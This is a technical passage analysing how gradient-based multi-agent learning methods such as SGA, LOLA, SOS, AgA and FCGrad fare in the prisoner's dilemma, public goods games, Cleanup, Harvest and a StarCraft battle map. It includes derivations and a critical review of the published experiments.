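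However, this result is partly due to a group objective. When DUOS trains against a copy of itself, Lee and colleagues credit both copies with the average of their two returns. In a symmetric game with one shared rule, that average fairly estimates what a single copy can expect, so in a sense each copy is still pursuing its own return. But the rule is optimized on the assumption that the other side will adopt it too, and separate owners who each train a rule for their own benefit can't be sure of that. SHAPER, for instance, trained only against plain gradient learners and learned never to swerve in Chicken. DUOS would not yield to it, and the two averaged 0.27 and 0.07 per round in a game where both could have had 3.

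## Can a stability correction find cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma?

The three views first differ on the prisoner's dilemma. Group-welfare methods include the partner's payoff in the update, and opponent shaping includes the effect of a player's behaviour on its partner's learning. SGA uses only ξ and J, so it has nothing useful to correct when the players meet once. If they meet repeatedly and remember the last round, cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and the outcome depends on which equilibrium the learners reach.

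### The one-shot game has no rotation

Let player 1 cooperate with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and player 2 with probability q = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ). The parameters x and y can then be any numbers, while p and q stay between 0 and 1. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, player 1's loss is −1 + p − 4q + pq, and player 2's is the same with p and q exchanged. The derivative of p with respect to x is p(1 − p), so

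ξ = (p(1 − p)(1 + q), q(1 − q)(1 + p)).

Both entries are positive everywhere, so plain gradient learners drift towards defection here too.

SGA changes this path only if A, the antisymmetric part of J, is nonzero. The upper off-diagonal entry of J is the rate at which player 1's slope changes with y, and the lower one is the rate at which player 2's slope changes with x. Both equal p(1 − p)q(1 − q), so J is symmetric and A is zero. SGA therefore takes the same steps as plain gradient learning for every λ.

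The off-diagonal entries of J are equal in any symmetric game with two actions, whatever the payoffs, so they match in the Stag Hunt and Chicken as well as in the prisoner's dilemma. If R is the payoff when both cooperate, S for cooperating alone, T for defecting alone and P for mutual defection, then the only term in either player's loss that contains both p and q is −(R − S − T + P)pq, and it is the same in both losses.

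All these games are potential games, so the players jointly minimize a single function. In this prisoner's dilemma, that function is φ = p + q + pq, which rises from 0 at mutual defection to 3 at mutual cooperation. Social welfare also rises, from 2 to 6, so the players are minimizing a function that is highest where they are best off as a pair. Letcher and colleagues require SGA to follow the potential in such games. This requirement is reasonable when the potential measures something the players want to reduce, but in the prisoner's dilemma it guarantees defection.

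In the public goods game, J is zero when players adjust their contributions directly, and a more complicated parametrization does not help. Even if a neural network chooses each contribution, neither player's slope depends on what the other contributes, so the blocks of J that link the players stay zero. Each remaining block is a matrix of second derivatives of one player's loss, which is always symmetric.

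### Doubling one player's payoffs

SGA and plain gradient learning differ if the game is not quite symmetric. If all of player 2's payoffs double, its slope doubles too, and the two off-diagonal entries of J become p(1 − p)q(1 − q) and 2p(1 − p)q(1 − q). The numbers below are for when both players cooperate half the time, and a positive number means a push towards defection.

| | Plain gradient, ξ | Correction, Aᵀξ | SGA with λ = 64 |
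|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.375 | 0.0234 | 1.875 |
| Player 2 | 0.75 | −0.0117 | 0 |

With λ = 1, the correction weakens player 2's push towards defection by less than 2 per cent. Player 2 starts to cooperate more only when λ exceeds 64, and by then player 1 is moving towards defection at more than five times its original speed.

Player 2's change of direction does not last either. In general, λ has to exceed

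4(1 + p) / (p²(1 − p)²(1 + q))

to reverse player 2's move. Player 1 cooperates less and less, and the threshold rises as p falls. At p = 0.1 and q = 0.5 it is already about 362. Whatever positive λ a designer picks, the threshold eventually passes it and player 2 goes back to defecting.

A negative λ only swaps the players' roles. It pushes player 2 towards defection and, if λ is below −16 at the starting point, makes player 1 cooperate more. No λ can push both players towards cooperation, because Aᵀξ is perpendicular to ξ. Both entries of ξ are positive, so a nonzero correction must have one positive and one negative entry.

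It is also odd that there is anything to correct, since the correction arises from the units of payment. Doubling one player's payoffs is like paying it in a different currency, and defection remains dominant for both players. The game still meets a broader definition of potential games, mentioned by Letcher and colleagues, which allows a separate positive weight for each player's loss. J is symmetric only when the weights are equal. The learners also don't circle, because the off-diagonal entries of J have the same sign and so its eigenvalues are all real.

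### Benefits that never enter the gradient

The one-shot result holds because, in any differentiable game, adding a function of only the other players' parameters to player 1's loss does not change the steps taken by plain gradient learning, SGA, consensus optimization or LookAhead. The added function's derivative with respect to player 1's own parameters is zero, so ξ stays the same everywhere. J also stays the same, because its entries are derivatives of ξ, and so do the matrices S and A, the function H and the rule for the sign of λ.

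These methods leave out what game theorists call the nonstrategic part of a game. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, split every game with finitely many actions into potential, harmonic and nonstrategic parts. The potential part represents the players' common interest, and the harmonic part represents their conflict. In the nonstrategic part, which *Decomposition of games* (2019) defines the same way, a player's payoff depends only on what the others do. Candogan and colleagues show that the nonstrategic part doesn't affect where the equilibria are but strongly affects how good they are.

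In the prisoner's dilemma, this part is the average of a player's payoffs over its own two actions. It is 4 if the partner cooperates (the average of 3 and 5) and 0.5 if the partner defects (the average of 0 and 1).

| Outcome | Player 1's payoff | Nonstrategic part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Only player 1 defects | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
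| Both defect | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

SGA would take the same steps if the players received only the remainder. In that game each player gets 0.5 from mutual defection and −1 from mutual cooperation, so there is no dilemma and defecting is the right choice.

The same can be done with a more natural change of rules. Subtract 3 from a player's payoff whenever its opponent cooperates.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
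|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in the original game, defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator and 1 point against a defector, so the learning path is unchanged. But both players now prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. A method that takes the same path in both games cannot reach the better of these two outcomes in both. Tuning λ does not change this, because for any given λ the method still takes the same path in both games.

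Candogan and colleagues prove the stronger result that changing only the nonstrategic part of a game can make its Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. So whether an equilibrium is efficient can depend entirely on payoffs that SGA does not use.

The group objective does differ between the two tables. In the original game, the slope of social welfare in p is 3 − 2q, which is always positive, so the group gradient leads to cooperation. After the subtraction, the slope is −2q, so the group gradient leads away from mutual cooperation.

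### Memory makes cooperation an equilibrium

Repeating the game is not enough to change this. Letcher (2018), in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, notes that if the players cannot condition their moves on earlier rounds, their total loss is the one-shot loss divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.96 this multiplies every loss by 25, which leaves A at zero.

With memory-one strategies, each made up of five probabilities of cooperating, the game really does change. Foerster and colleagues derive player 1's exact discounted payoff:

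V₁ = p₀ᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹r₁.

The vector p₀ holds the probabilities of the four outcomes in the opening round, in the order both cooperate, only player 1 cooperates, only player 2 cooperates, both defect. The vector r₁ holds player 1's payoffs for them, here −1, −3, 0 and −2. P is a four-by-four matrix with one row for each possible previous round. If the players cooperate with probabilities a and b after that round, the row is

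(ab, a(1 − b), (1 − a)b, (1 − a)(1 − b)).

(The paper prints the third entry as (a − 1)b, which would make a probability negative.) The inverse matrix gives the expected discounted number of visits to each outcome. Two tit-for-tat players receive −1 in every round, for a discounted total of −25 each at γ = 0.96, while two unconditional defectors each total −50. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns these totals into the per-round averages that papers usually report.

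The deduction of 3 whenever the partner cooperates now depends on both players' parameters, because how often the partner cooperates depends on how the player treats it. The partner's cooperation therefore enters the player's own gradient, so the benefits of cooperation can affect SGA's updates, which they can't in the one-shot game.

How strongly a partner must respond before cooperation pays is easy to work out. With these payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives its partner 2, whatever the partner does. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability a after the player cooperates and d after the player defects. Cooperating now costs 1 and raises the partner's probability of cooperating next round by a − d, which is worth 2γ(a − d). So cooperation pays when

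a − d > 1/(2γ),

or about 0.52 when γ = 0.96. Tit-for-tat has a gap of 1, so a player that faces it does best to cooperate. Somebody who always defects has a gap of 0.

Tit-for-tat is only one of many cooperative equilibria. In *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) study games without discounting in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. Under the conditions they list, a player who always repays cooperation can forgive a defection with any probability up to 1 − c/b and still sustain full cooperation. In the game above, that limit is one half. A player's responses to outcomes that never occur don't affect its payoff, so the cooperative equilibria form whole regions. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) likewise describes repeated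 cooperation as a family of strategies that cooperate after either outcome in which the player itself cooperated and can respond in any way to the other two.

SGA's convergence theorem does not favour tit-for-tat or permanent defection, because it covers neither. The theorem needs a fixed point where J is invertible. With logistic strategies, a probability of exactly 0 or 1 requires an infinite parameter, so learners can only approach these equilibria, and every entry of J shrinks to zero as they do. The correction λAᵀξ also fades faster than ξ, because A shrinks too. Close to either equilibrium, SGA therefore behaves more and more like plain gradient learning.

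### Why learners that start at 50 per cent drift towards defection

If both players start out cooperating with probability 0.5 after every outcome, neither responds to the other. The gap a − d is zero, and defecting gains 1 point per round without lowering later payoffs, so all ten slopes point towards defection. With γ = 0.96, the slope is 1.5 for each of the four responses and 0.25 for the opening move. One step of plain gradient learning with α = 1 cuts the probability of cooperating after each outcome from 0.5 to 0.18. Neither player responds to the other after this step either, so both still have the same reason to defect.

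SGA has something to correct in this game because A is not zero. Each player now has several parameters, so the blocks of J that link the players no longer have to match. *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games* (2021) notes that the full repeated dilemma has complex eigenvalues, which produce rotation, while a simplified version has only real ones.

The correction even points in a useful direction, because it includes a term that reduces the size of the partner's gradient. At this starting point that gradient pushes towards defection, and one way to weaken it is to reward cooperation and punish defection. A single step from the 50 per cent start, with α = 1 and λ = 1, gives these probabilities of cooperating.

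| Method | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient learning | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| LookAhead | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| SGA | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| LOLA and SOS | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.98 |

Only LOLA and SOS end the step with a gap above 0.52, where self-interest begins to favour cooperation. (Consensus optimization is hard to place in the table, because its step also makes a player's response depend on its own last move.)

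If cooperation has cost c and benefit b, LookAhead separates the two responses by an amount proportional to c², SGA with λ = 1 by an amount proportional to c(b + c)/2, and LOLA by an amount proportional to b² + c². LOLA's b² term comes from its shaping term, which multiplies together the benefits that the two players give each other. SGA's correction has only one factor of b, which comes from the partner's own slope.

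SGA also stops at points where a shaping learner would continue. A partner facing a gap of exactly 0.52 earns the same whether it cooperates or defects, so its gradient is zero and SGA has nothing left to reduce. LaPorte and colleagues call strategies that create this indifference equalizers, and find that all resting points in the interior of their game's strategy space are of this kind. A shaping learner continues because it still gains from making the partner cooperate more.

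With these numbers, SGA is close to the threshold, and λ = 1.1 would take it across on the first step, with a gap of 0.54. That does not establish that a larger λ would lead to tit-for-tat. From other starting points, the sign rule can make λ negative, which reverses the correction. The comparison again depends on units, because it assumes that the players learn on their discounted totals. If they learned on the average per round, which is 25 times smaller, SGA's correction would shrink from 109 per cent of the plain gradient to about 4 per cent.

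### The test in the repeated game

Letcher and colleagues compared the methods in this game when they introduced SOS. They used the payoffs −1, −3, 0 and −2, a discount factor of 0.96 and a step size of 1, and did 300 training runs with each method. Both players in a run used the same method and exact gradients. Their starting parameters were drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, centred on a 50 per cent chance of cooperating.

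| Method | What the players mostly learned | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient learning | Defection | Near 2 |
| LookAhead | Defection | Near 2 |
| Consensus optimization | Defection | Near 2 |
| SGA | Defection | Near 2 |
| LOLA | Tit-for-tat | Near 1 |
| SOS | Tit-for-tat | Near 1 |

The four methods that mostly defected are the ones that use only ξ and J.

Letcher's thesis describes an earlier version of the test, without consensus optimization, in which each run lasted 500 steps and λ had a size of 1. SGA did slightly better than LookAhead, which did slightly better than plain gradient learning, but all three stayed close to a loss of 2. The calculation of the first step gives the same order. The thesis and the paper share a lead author and nearly the same set-up, so they amount to one piece of evidence about SGA. Neither varied the size of λ enough to show whether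 a stronger correction would have done better.

Foerster and colleagues report that plain gradient learners played tit-for-tat 20.8 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent for LOLA learners. The thesis explains that the plain learners had in fact learned almost no reciprocity. The measure is based on both players' responses together in each of the five situations, and a pair that always defects scores 20 per cent because it matches tit-for-tat in one of them, after mutual defection.

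Foerster and colleagues found the same pattern with gradients estimated from sampled play. Plain learners scored 20 per cent and averaged −1.98 per round, while LOLA learners scored 66.4 per cent and averaged −1.17. Lee and colleagues still treated the result for plain learners as standard in 2026, writing that such learners often converge to mutual defection in this game.

### When plain learners do cooperate

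However, self-interested gradient learners do not inevitably defect. LaPorte and colleagues studied a population in which everyone plays nearly the same memory-one strategy and slightly different strategies spread if they earn more. The population's strategy then moves along the gradient of a player's own payoff, with the partner's strategy held fixed. This is mathematically equivalent to plain gradient learning by two players who always have the same strategy and take tiny steps.

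They set the cost of cooperating to a tenth of its benefit and followed the dynamics from 6561 evenly spaced starting strategies, stopping each run if its strategy reached the edge of the allowed range.

| Where the dynamics ended | Starting points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 1835 | 28% |
| Full defection | 1375 | 21% |
| Elsewhere on the boundary | 2964 | 45% |
| An equalizer in the interior | 387 | 6% |

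Without any correction or shaping, more starting points led to full cooperation than to full defection. Yet all four probabilities of cooperating initially fell at 3269 starting points, and all four rose at only 1424. A path can evidently head towards defection at first and turn towards cooperation later. In one example, where strategies respond only to how many players cooperated, the cooperation rate rises, falls and then rises again to one.

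The most important difference from Letcher and colleagues' test is probably how much a player loses by cooperating. In that test, the player loses half of what the partner gains. If the player loses only a tenth, the partner needs to be just 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection for cooperation to benefit the player. If the partner reacts only to the player's last move, and its two response probabilities are drawn the way Letcher and colleagues drew their starting values, then with a discount factor of 0.96 the gap is large enough about 4 per cent of the time when the player loses half of the partner's gain, and about 37 per cent of the time when the player loses a tenth.

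The two studies also differ in how they discount future payoffs, how they choose starting points and whether the players can have different strategies, so the gap in outcomes is not due only to how much a player gives up by cooperating. Still, the version of the prisoner's dilemma that researchers usually use to compare learning methods is hard for plain learners, and a method that fails there may succeed in a version where players give up little by cooperating.

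LaPorte and colleagues also found that the cooperative strategies that are stable against small changes outnumber those that are full Nash equilibria. This helps gradient learners, which only make small changes. They can keep cooperating even where switching to a very different strategy would raise their payoff, because they never try such a large change.

### Where stability could help cooperation

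The best reply on SGA's behalf is that it was never meant to turn defectors into cooperators, and that it can still help when cooperation is already a stable point nearby. Rotation could keep learners from reaching such a point or from staying there. A small change to the game from the first SGA experiment provides an example. Let the losses be

½x² + 10xy + 2y² for player 1 and ½y² − 10xy + 2x² for player 2.

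The total loss is 2.5(x² + y²), so the origin is best for the group, and neither player can gain by moving away from it unilaterally. The added terms, 2y² and 2x², depend only on the other player's parameter, so the learners follow the same paths as in the original experiment. Plain gradient learning with a step size of 0.032 therefore diverges from the origin, while SGA reaches it, so better stability is enough to get the players to the best group outcome in this game.

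The same example also shows the limit of the reply. If the two added terms are −2y² and −2x² instead, the total loss becomes −1.5(x² + y²), and the origin is the worst point for the group. SGA still converges to it just as reliably, because the change does not affect ξ or J. A designer therefore has to know beforehand that the stable point is a good one.

Stag Hunts fit the reply better, because hunting together is an equilibrium even when the game is played once. But the one-shot version is a symmetric game with two actions, so SGA again takes the same steps as plain gradient learning. If hunting together gives each player 2, hunting alone gives 0 and foraging gives 1, a player does better by hunting only when the partner hunts with a probability above one half, and SGA does not change that threshold.

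Letcher's thesis also tested the repeated version with these payoffs. The share of situations in which both players hunted the stag was only 5 to 10 percentage points higher under LOLA and SOS than under SGA, LookAhead and plain gradient learning, although LOLA and SOS earned clearly more. SGA and plain learners therefore learn strategies much closer to those of the shaping methods when cooperating does not require resisting a temptation to defect. Plain learners did about as well as SGA on this measure, so the smaller gap is mostly due to the game rather than to SGA.

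## What the group-welfare methods achieved in experiments

AgA and FCGrad, unlike SGA, use the group objective. Li and colleagues tried AgA in five games and report that it got the best group result in every game they scored. Kim and Sycara later ran AgA in their own versions of Cleanup and Harvest, where it did much worse.

### Two small games

In the first game, player 1 controls x and receives sin(xy + y²), while player 2 controls y and receives cos(1 + x − (1 + y)²) + xy². Plain gradient learning, SGA and consensus optimization stopped at unstable points or local peaks. The group gradient and AgA both reached the highest area on the map that Li and colleagues plot, though the game has no highest point overall because xy² can grow without limit. Player 1's reward stayed high along AgA's path but dipped several times along the group gradient's. AgA took 100 steps, compared with 65 for the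 group gradient. With only one path per method, the comparison illustrates the idea but is weak evidence.

Of these experiments, only the public goods game includes scores for SGA. Each method ran 50 times from different starting points, for 100 steps each time. Welfare is 3 when everyone contributes fully and 2 when no one contributes. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same.

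| Method | Average welfare | Equality | Welfare expected from speed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient learning | 2.32 | 0.92 | 2.32 (used to set the speed) |
| SGA | 2.31 | 0.92 | 2.32 |
| Consensus optimization | 2.31 | 0.93 | 2.32 |
| Reward mixing | 2.68 | 0.94 | 2.68 if w = 1 |
| Group gradient | 2.81 | 0.94 | 2.83 |
| AgA | 2.90 | 0.96 | 2.93 if λ = −1, 2.68 if λ = 1 |

SGA and consensus optimization match plain gradient learning, as expected in a game whose Jacobian is zero. AgA's lead over the group gradient is harder to interpret because neither method had finished when the runs stopped.

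The last column is calculated by assuming that players adjust their contributions directly and that starting contributions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over 100 steps, a plain gradient learner's contribution falls by d or stops at zero, so average welfare ends at 2 + (1 − d)²/2. The reported 2.32 implies that d is about 0.2. A method that raises contributions k times as fast as the plain learner lowers them should end at 3 − (1 − kd)²/2. The group gradient is twice as steep as a player's own gradient, so k is 2.

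For AgA, k depends on the sign of λ. In this game, each player's own gradient is minus one half of its group gradient. AgA should be slower than the group gradient when λ = 1, because the two gradients partly cancel. When λ = −1, they add up, and AgA takes steps one and a half times as large. The reported score fits λ = −1. If players adjust their contributions directly, the expression in the sign rule is zero, so the sign depends on how the program treats zero. If contributions are a gently curved function of the parameters, the expression is normally negative.

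AgA probably did better in this test because it took larger steps than the group gradient in the same direction. A larger step size would have given the group gradient the same advantage, and with enough steps both methods reach full contribution. The test does show that methods which use the group objective raise contributions, while SGA does not.

### Cleanup and Harvest

In the grid worlds, Li and colleagues trained five agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much a strategy changes in one update. They trained the agents for 20 million steps in Cleanup and 10 million in Harvest, with three runs per method. They did not include SGA in this comparison, so the results provide no direct evidence of how SGA behaves in a sequential social dilemma.

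In Cleanup, AgA reached an average social welfare of 105.15, about 56 per cent more than the second-best method, reward mixing with a weight on social welfare. In Harvest, it scored 33.55 points higher than the second-best method, social value orientation (SVO). SVO is a hand-designed reward that depends on the ratio between the others' earnings and an agent's own.

These leads are smaller than the effect of a single hit with the beam, which lowers the group's total score by 51 points. AgA's lead in Cleanup was about 38 points, so one fewer hit per episode would more than account for it, and the same is true in Harvest. Without separate counts of apples, cleaning and hits, it is unclear whether AgA's agents cooperated more over the shared resource or just fought less. Fighting less also helps the group, but it is different from learning to clean the river.

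The equality scores show how the result varies with λ.

| Method | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient learning | 0.973 | 0.841 |
| Group gradient | 0.975 | 0.948 |
| Consensus optimization | 0.950 | 0.903 |
| SVO | 0.974 | 0.902 |
| Reward mixing | 0.972 | 0.946 |
| AgA, λ = 0.1 | 0.981 | 0.940 |
| AgA, λ = 1 | 0.988 | 0.956 |
| AgA, λ = 100 | 0.982 | 0.959 |
| AgA, λ = 1000 | 0.980 | 0.905 |

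The gap between plain gradient learning and the other methods in Cleanup is large, but some of it may come from the experimental setup. The plain learners each had their own network, while the agents in all the other experiments shared one. Agents that share a network and start in random positions have the same expected return under any learning rule. AgA's lead over the group gradient in Cleanup, 0.959 against 0.948, is no larger than the standard deviation of either score.

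An earlier version of the paper, from February 2024, gives different numbers, based on the highest welfare reached during training. In Cleanup, this was 83.90 for AgA and 72.02 for the group gradient, a lead of 16 per cent. In Harvest, it was 683.42 for AgA, 667.37 for consensus optimization and 625.80 for the group gradient. The best λ in Harvest was 0.1 in that version and 100 in the published one. A different way of scoring may explain some of the change, but a thousandfold difference suggests that three runs are too few to identify the best value reliably.

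### What λ and its sign contribute

Li and colleagues settled on λ = 100 as the default for the larger games because it gave the highest welfare of the four values. That is a strange setting for a method meant to add altruism. Dividing the update by λ leaves its direction unchanged and gives

ξ + Hcξc + ξc/λ.

Equality in Cleanup fell from 0.959 at λ = 100 to 0.905 at λ = 1000. This drop is unexpected because the group gradient ξc has a weight of only 0.01 in the first setting and 0.001 in the second, so the two should behave almost alike unless ξc is much larger than the rest of the update. They should be especially similar with an optimizer such as Adam, which largely cancels the overall scale of a gradient.

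Most of the weight AgA gives to group welfare at λ = 100 must therefore come from the second-order term Hcξc or the sign rule. The experiments tested only the sign rule, by comparing AgA with a version in which λ is always positive. In the game with sines and cosines, AgA was about six steps ahead of this version after 40 steps. In Cleanup and Harvest, the version without the rule gained less welfare in the second half of training. In the StarCraft game, the two learned equally fast at first, but AgA settled at a higher win rate.

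The sign rule helped in all these comparisons, which is decent evidence for using it. The results don't support Corollary 4.3, whose proof contains an error. At λ = 100 the rule also does far more than adjust an angle, because a negative λ reverses nearly the whole update, and each agent's own gradient then pushes it to earn less. Why this helps is an open question. Testing AgA without Hcξc would show whether the second derivatives are worth computing, but the published ablations do not include that test.

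### A selfish version of StarCraft

The largest test uses a battle map from the video game StarCraft II. Ten agents each control one unit (seven Marines, two Marauders and a Medivac) and fight twelve computer-controlled enemies. (The paper's appendix lists twelve enemies, but its main text lists eleven.) All agents share one reward in the original version, but in Li and colleagues' version, Selfish-MMM2, each agent gets a reward only for the damage it inflicts itself and a penalty if its unit dies.

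This penalizes taking risks for the team. The Medivac is worst off because it heals other units but has no weapon, so it cannot earn any damage reward. Its role is similar to a cleaner's in Cleanup.

AgA won 92.64 per cent of battles, a reported 23.61 per cent above reward mixing, the next best method. Reward mixing therefore won about 69 per cent of battles if the difference is in percentage points, or 75 per cent if it is relative. AgA's win rate here is its most impressive result, because the gap is wide and the game is much larger than the others. Its ten agents each have 18 possible actions, which gives 18¹⁰ joint actions, compared with 9⁵ in Cleanup.

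For comparison, *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) tested four learning algorithms on the original map. The best, QMIX, had a median win rate of 69 per cent, and none of the others exceeded 1 per cent. AgA runs on top of a newer algorithm, a version of PPO that trains the agents together, so its higher figure does not mean that selfish rewards made the map easier or that AgA caused the difference.

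The win rate is also an indirect measure of cooperation. Selfish-MMM2 drops the original game's rewards of 10 points for each kill and 200 for a victory, so winning doesn't directly add to an agent's own reward or to the sum of all rewards. The researchers also didn't measure what agents earn by cooperating and defecting, as Hughes and colleagues had done for Cleanup and Harvest. Selfish-MMM2 is clearly a mixed-motive game, but it has not yet been shown to be a social dilemma.

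### The FCGrad tests

Kim and Sycara ran their experiments in SocialJAX and made the games deliberately unfair. In Cleanup, two of the four agents always start near the orchard and two near the waste. In Harvest, two start near the apples and two further away. They ran each method four times and measured the mean return, the geometric mean (which low returns pull down), and the return of the worst-off agent.

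The FCGrad experiments compared FCGrad and AgA with individual rewards, the group's average reward, inequity aversion and two simpler ways of combining gradients. "Weighted" always takes the weighted average that FCGrad uses when the gradients don't conflict. PCGrad removes the conflicting component from both gradients and averages what is left. The gradient-combining methods used the same network design and differed only in the update rule, so comparing them isolates the rule's effect better than the comparison in the AgA paper does.

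In Cleanup, FCGrad had the best geometric mean and the best result for the worst-off agent, while its mean return was about the same as that of agents trained on the group's reward. Among those agents, one took most of the apples while another mainly cleaned. Agents trained with AgA, individual rewards or inequity aversion struggled to learn the game at all. In Harvest, FCGrad came first on all three measures, and AgA beat the methods that rely mostly on individual rewards.

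Kim and Sycara write in the abstract of their published paper that FCGrad outperforms the baselines in social welfare. That claim is too strong for Cleanup, where they found FCGrad only comparable to training directly on the group's reward. FCGrad's advantage there is in how the agents share the welfare.

Their Gini coefficients follow, with lower values meaning more equal returns.

| Method | Unfair coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
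|---|---|---|---|
| Group reward | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Individual rewards | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Weighted | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

FCGrad produced the most equal returns in two of the games. In Harvest, inequity aversion produced slightly more equal returns than FCGrad, but they were much lower. A plain weighted average of the two gradients (the Weighted row), with no second derivatives and no sign rule, produced more equal returns than AgA in the coin game and Cleanup. AgA's returns were more equal only in Harvest.

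The unfair coin game is the Coin Game with 15 green coins for every red one. Collecting only its own colour would give the green agent 15 of every 16 points and the pair a total of 16. This is the best outcome for the group, but it has a Gini coefficient of 0.44, close to the 0.474 of agents trained on the group's reward. (With individual rewards, the coefficient exceeds 0.5. With two agents, that can happen only if one of them ends below zero, presumably the green agent, since the red agent often takes its coins.)

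To equalize the returns, the green agent has to let the red agent take some green coins. For each one, the red agent gains 1 point and the green agent loses 3, counting the point it gave up and the penalty of 2. With 16 coins, the returns are equal when the red agent takes 3.5 green coins on average. Each agent then has 4.5 points, and their total drops from 16 to 9.

Perfect equality in this game therefore reduces the group's welfare by 44 per cent. FCGrad comes close to an equal division, with a coefficient of 0.010. This result shows that FCGrad promotes fairness, but it is little evidence about cooperation, because in the original Coin Game a red agent that takes green coins is defecting. AgA is designed to optimise the group objective, so its higher inequality in the coin game does not count against it in the same way as its failure in Cleanup.

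### Why the two studies disagree

In Cleanup, Li and colleagues report an equality of 0.959 for AgA, which corresponds to a Gini coefficient of 0.04, while Kim and Sycara found a coefficient of 0.331. The two papers write the coefficient differently, but the formulas are equivalent. The experiments differ in several other ways.

| | Li and colleagues | Kim and Sycara |
|---|---|---|
| Code | An open-source version of the original grid worlds | SocialJAX |
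| Agents in Cleanup and Harvest | 5 | 4 |
| Starting positions | Not deliberately unequal | Fixed and unequal |
| Networks | Shared, except for plain learners | One per agent |
| Group objective | Total reward with a fairness term | Average reward |
| λ for AgA | 100, chosen from four values | Not reported |
| Other baselines | SVO, reward mixing, consensus optimization | Inequity aversion, PCGrad, Weighted |
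| Runs per method | 3 | 4 |

The starting positions and the separate networks probably explain most of the inequality. Training on the group's objective gave a Gini coefficient of 0.05 in one study and 0.558 in the other, an even larger difference than for AgA. An agent that has its own network and always starts near the waste can specialize in cleaning, while one that starts near the orchard can specialize in eating. Agents that share a network and swap places cannot divide the work as permanently.

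The choice of λ might explain why AgA struggled to learn Cleanup. In the earlier study, the wrong λ was enough to lower both welfare and equality. Kim and Sycara tuned FCGrad's weight β for each game but did not say whether they also tuned λ for each game. Inequality does not explain the difficulty, since agents trained on the group's reward learned Cleanup well in the same environment.

Another possible cause is a sign error in Kim and Sycara's version of AgA. AgA minimizes losses, but they rewrite it for returns, which agents maximize. This should reverse the sign of the second-order term, but their printed formula keeps it positive. For example, a group return of −x²/2 is highest at x = 0. At x = 1, its gradient and second derivative are both −1, so the second-order term, their product, is +1. With a positive λ, adding this term to the gradient pushes x away from 0, whereas AgA's original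 term pushes x towards it. The sign rule can correct this by making λ negative, but that also reverses the agent's own gradient. If the code follows the formula, the experiments tested a different method from AgA. The code may well compute losses and get the sign right, in which case only the printed formula is wrong.

So far, this appears to be the only independent test of AgA. Newer papers test other methods in the same games, but with different rules. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), an agent that is hit moves to a random place instead of losing 50 points, and agents still fired 50 to 100 times per episode at the end of training in Cleanup. With a 50-point penalty, three hits would subtract 150 points, more than AgA's average welfare of 105. Xu and colleagues ran their fairness experiments in another version of Cleanup, from the test suite Melting Pot 2.0.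 A score from one version is therefore weak evidence of how a method would do in another. Only rerunning AgA and FCGrad in the same environment, with both tuned equally well, could show which is better.

### How much design by hand remains

Li and colleagues offer AgA as an alternative to manual design, but in Cleanup and Harvest their group objective is not simply the total reward. They use

Σ [rᵢ − k(1 − arctan(Rᵢ/rᵢ))],

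where rᵢ is agent i's reward, Rᵢ is the sum of the others' rewards and k is a constant that the designer chooses. The paper does not give its value.

The extra term favours equal division. It adds 1.63k to the objective when five agents earn the same positive amount, but only 1.28k when one agent earns nearly everything. The term also changes abruptly at zero. When the others earn a lot, an agent with a tiny positive reward adds 0.57k, but one with a tiny negative reward subtracts 2.57k. Negative rewards are likely in a game with fines of 50 points, so the term may discourage fighting as well as inequality.

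This formula is also the SVO baseline's hand-designed reward, summed over all agents. AgA's results in the two grid worlds therefore come from applying a gradient adjustment to a hand-designed objective, and they do not show what AgA achieves without such an objective.

It is unclear whether the group-gradient baseline received the same fairness term. The February 2024 version lists it among the methods that did, along with consensus optimization and AgA, but the published version lists only the other two. Appendix E does not resolve this, because it gives the formula only for SVO and states only that consensus optimization and AgA use both individual and group losses. If the baseline trained on the plain total, AgA's lead over it could come from the fairness term instead of the update rule. Running both methods with and without the term would separate the two effects.

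FCGrad does better on this point, since its group objective is the plain average of the agents' rewards. But it also has a parameter β, which Kim and Sycara describe as reflecting how much cooperation a task requires over self-interest. They set β to 0.5 in the coin game, 0.7 in Cleanup and 0.8 in Harvest. In their Harvest tests, values between 0.7 and 0.8 gave the best geometric mean. A designer who does not know how much cooperation a new game requires would have to search for β, as Hughes and colleagues searched for weights on guilt and envy.

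Li and colleagues count inequity aversion among the hand-crafted designs, although it uses only rewards. AgA's fairness term also uses only rewards, so by the same standard AgA in Cleanup and Harvest is hand-crafted too. The fairness term does take less work than rewarding agents for cleaning in one game and for restraint in the other, because the same formula served both games and nobody had to tell the agents that waste stops apples from growing.

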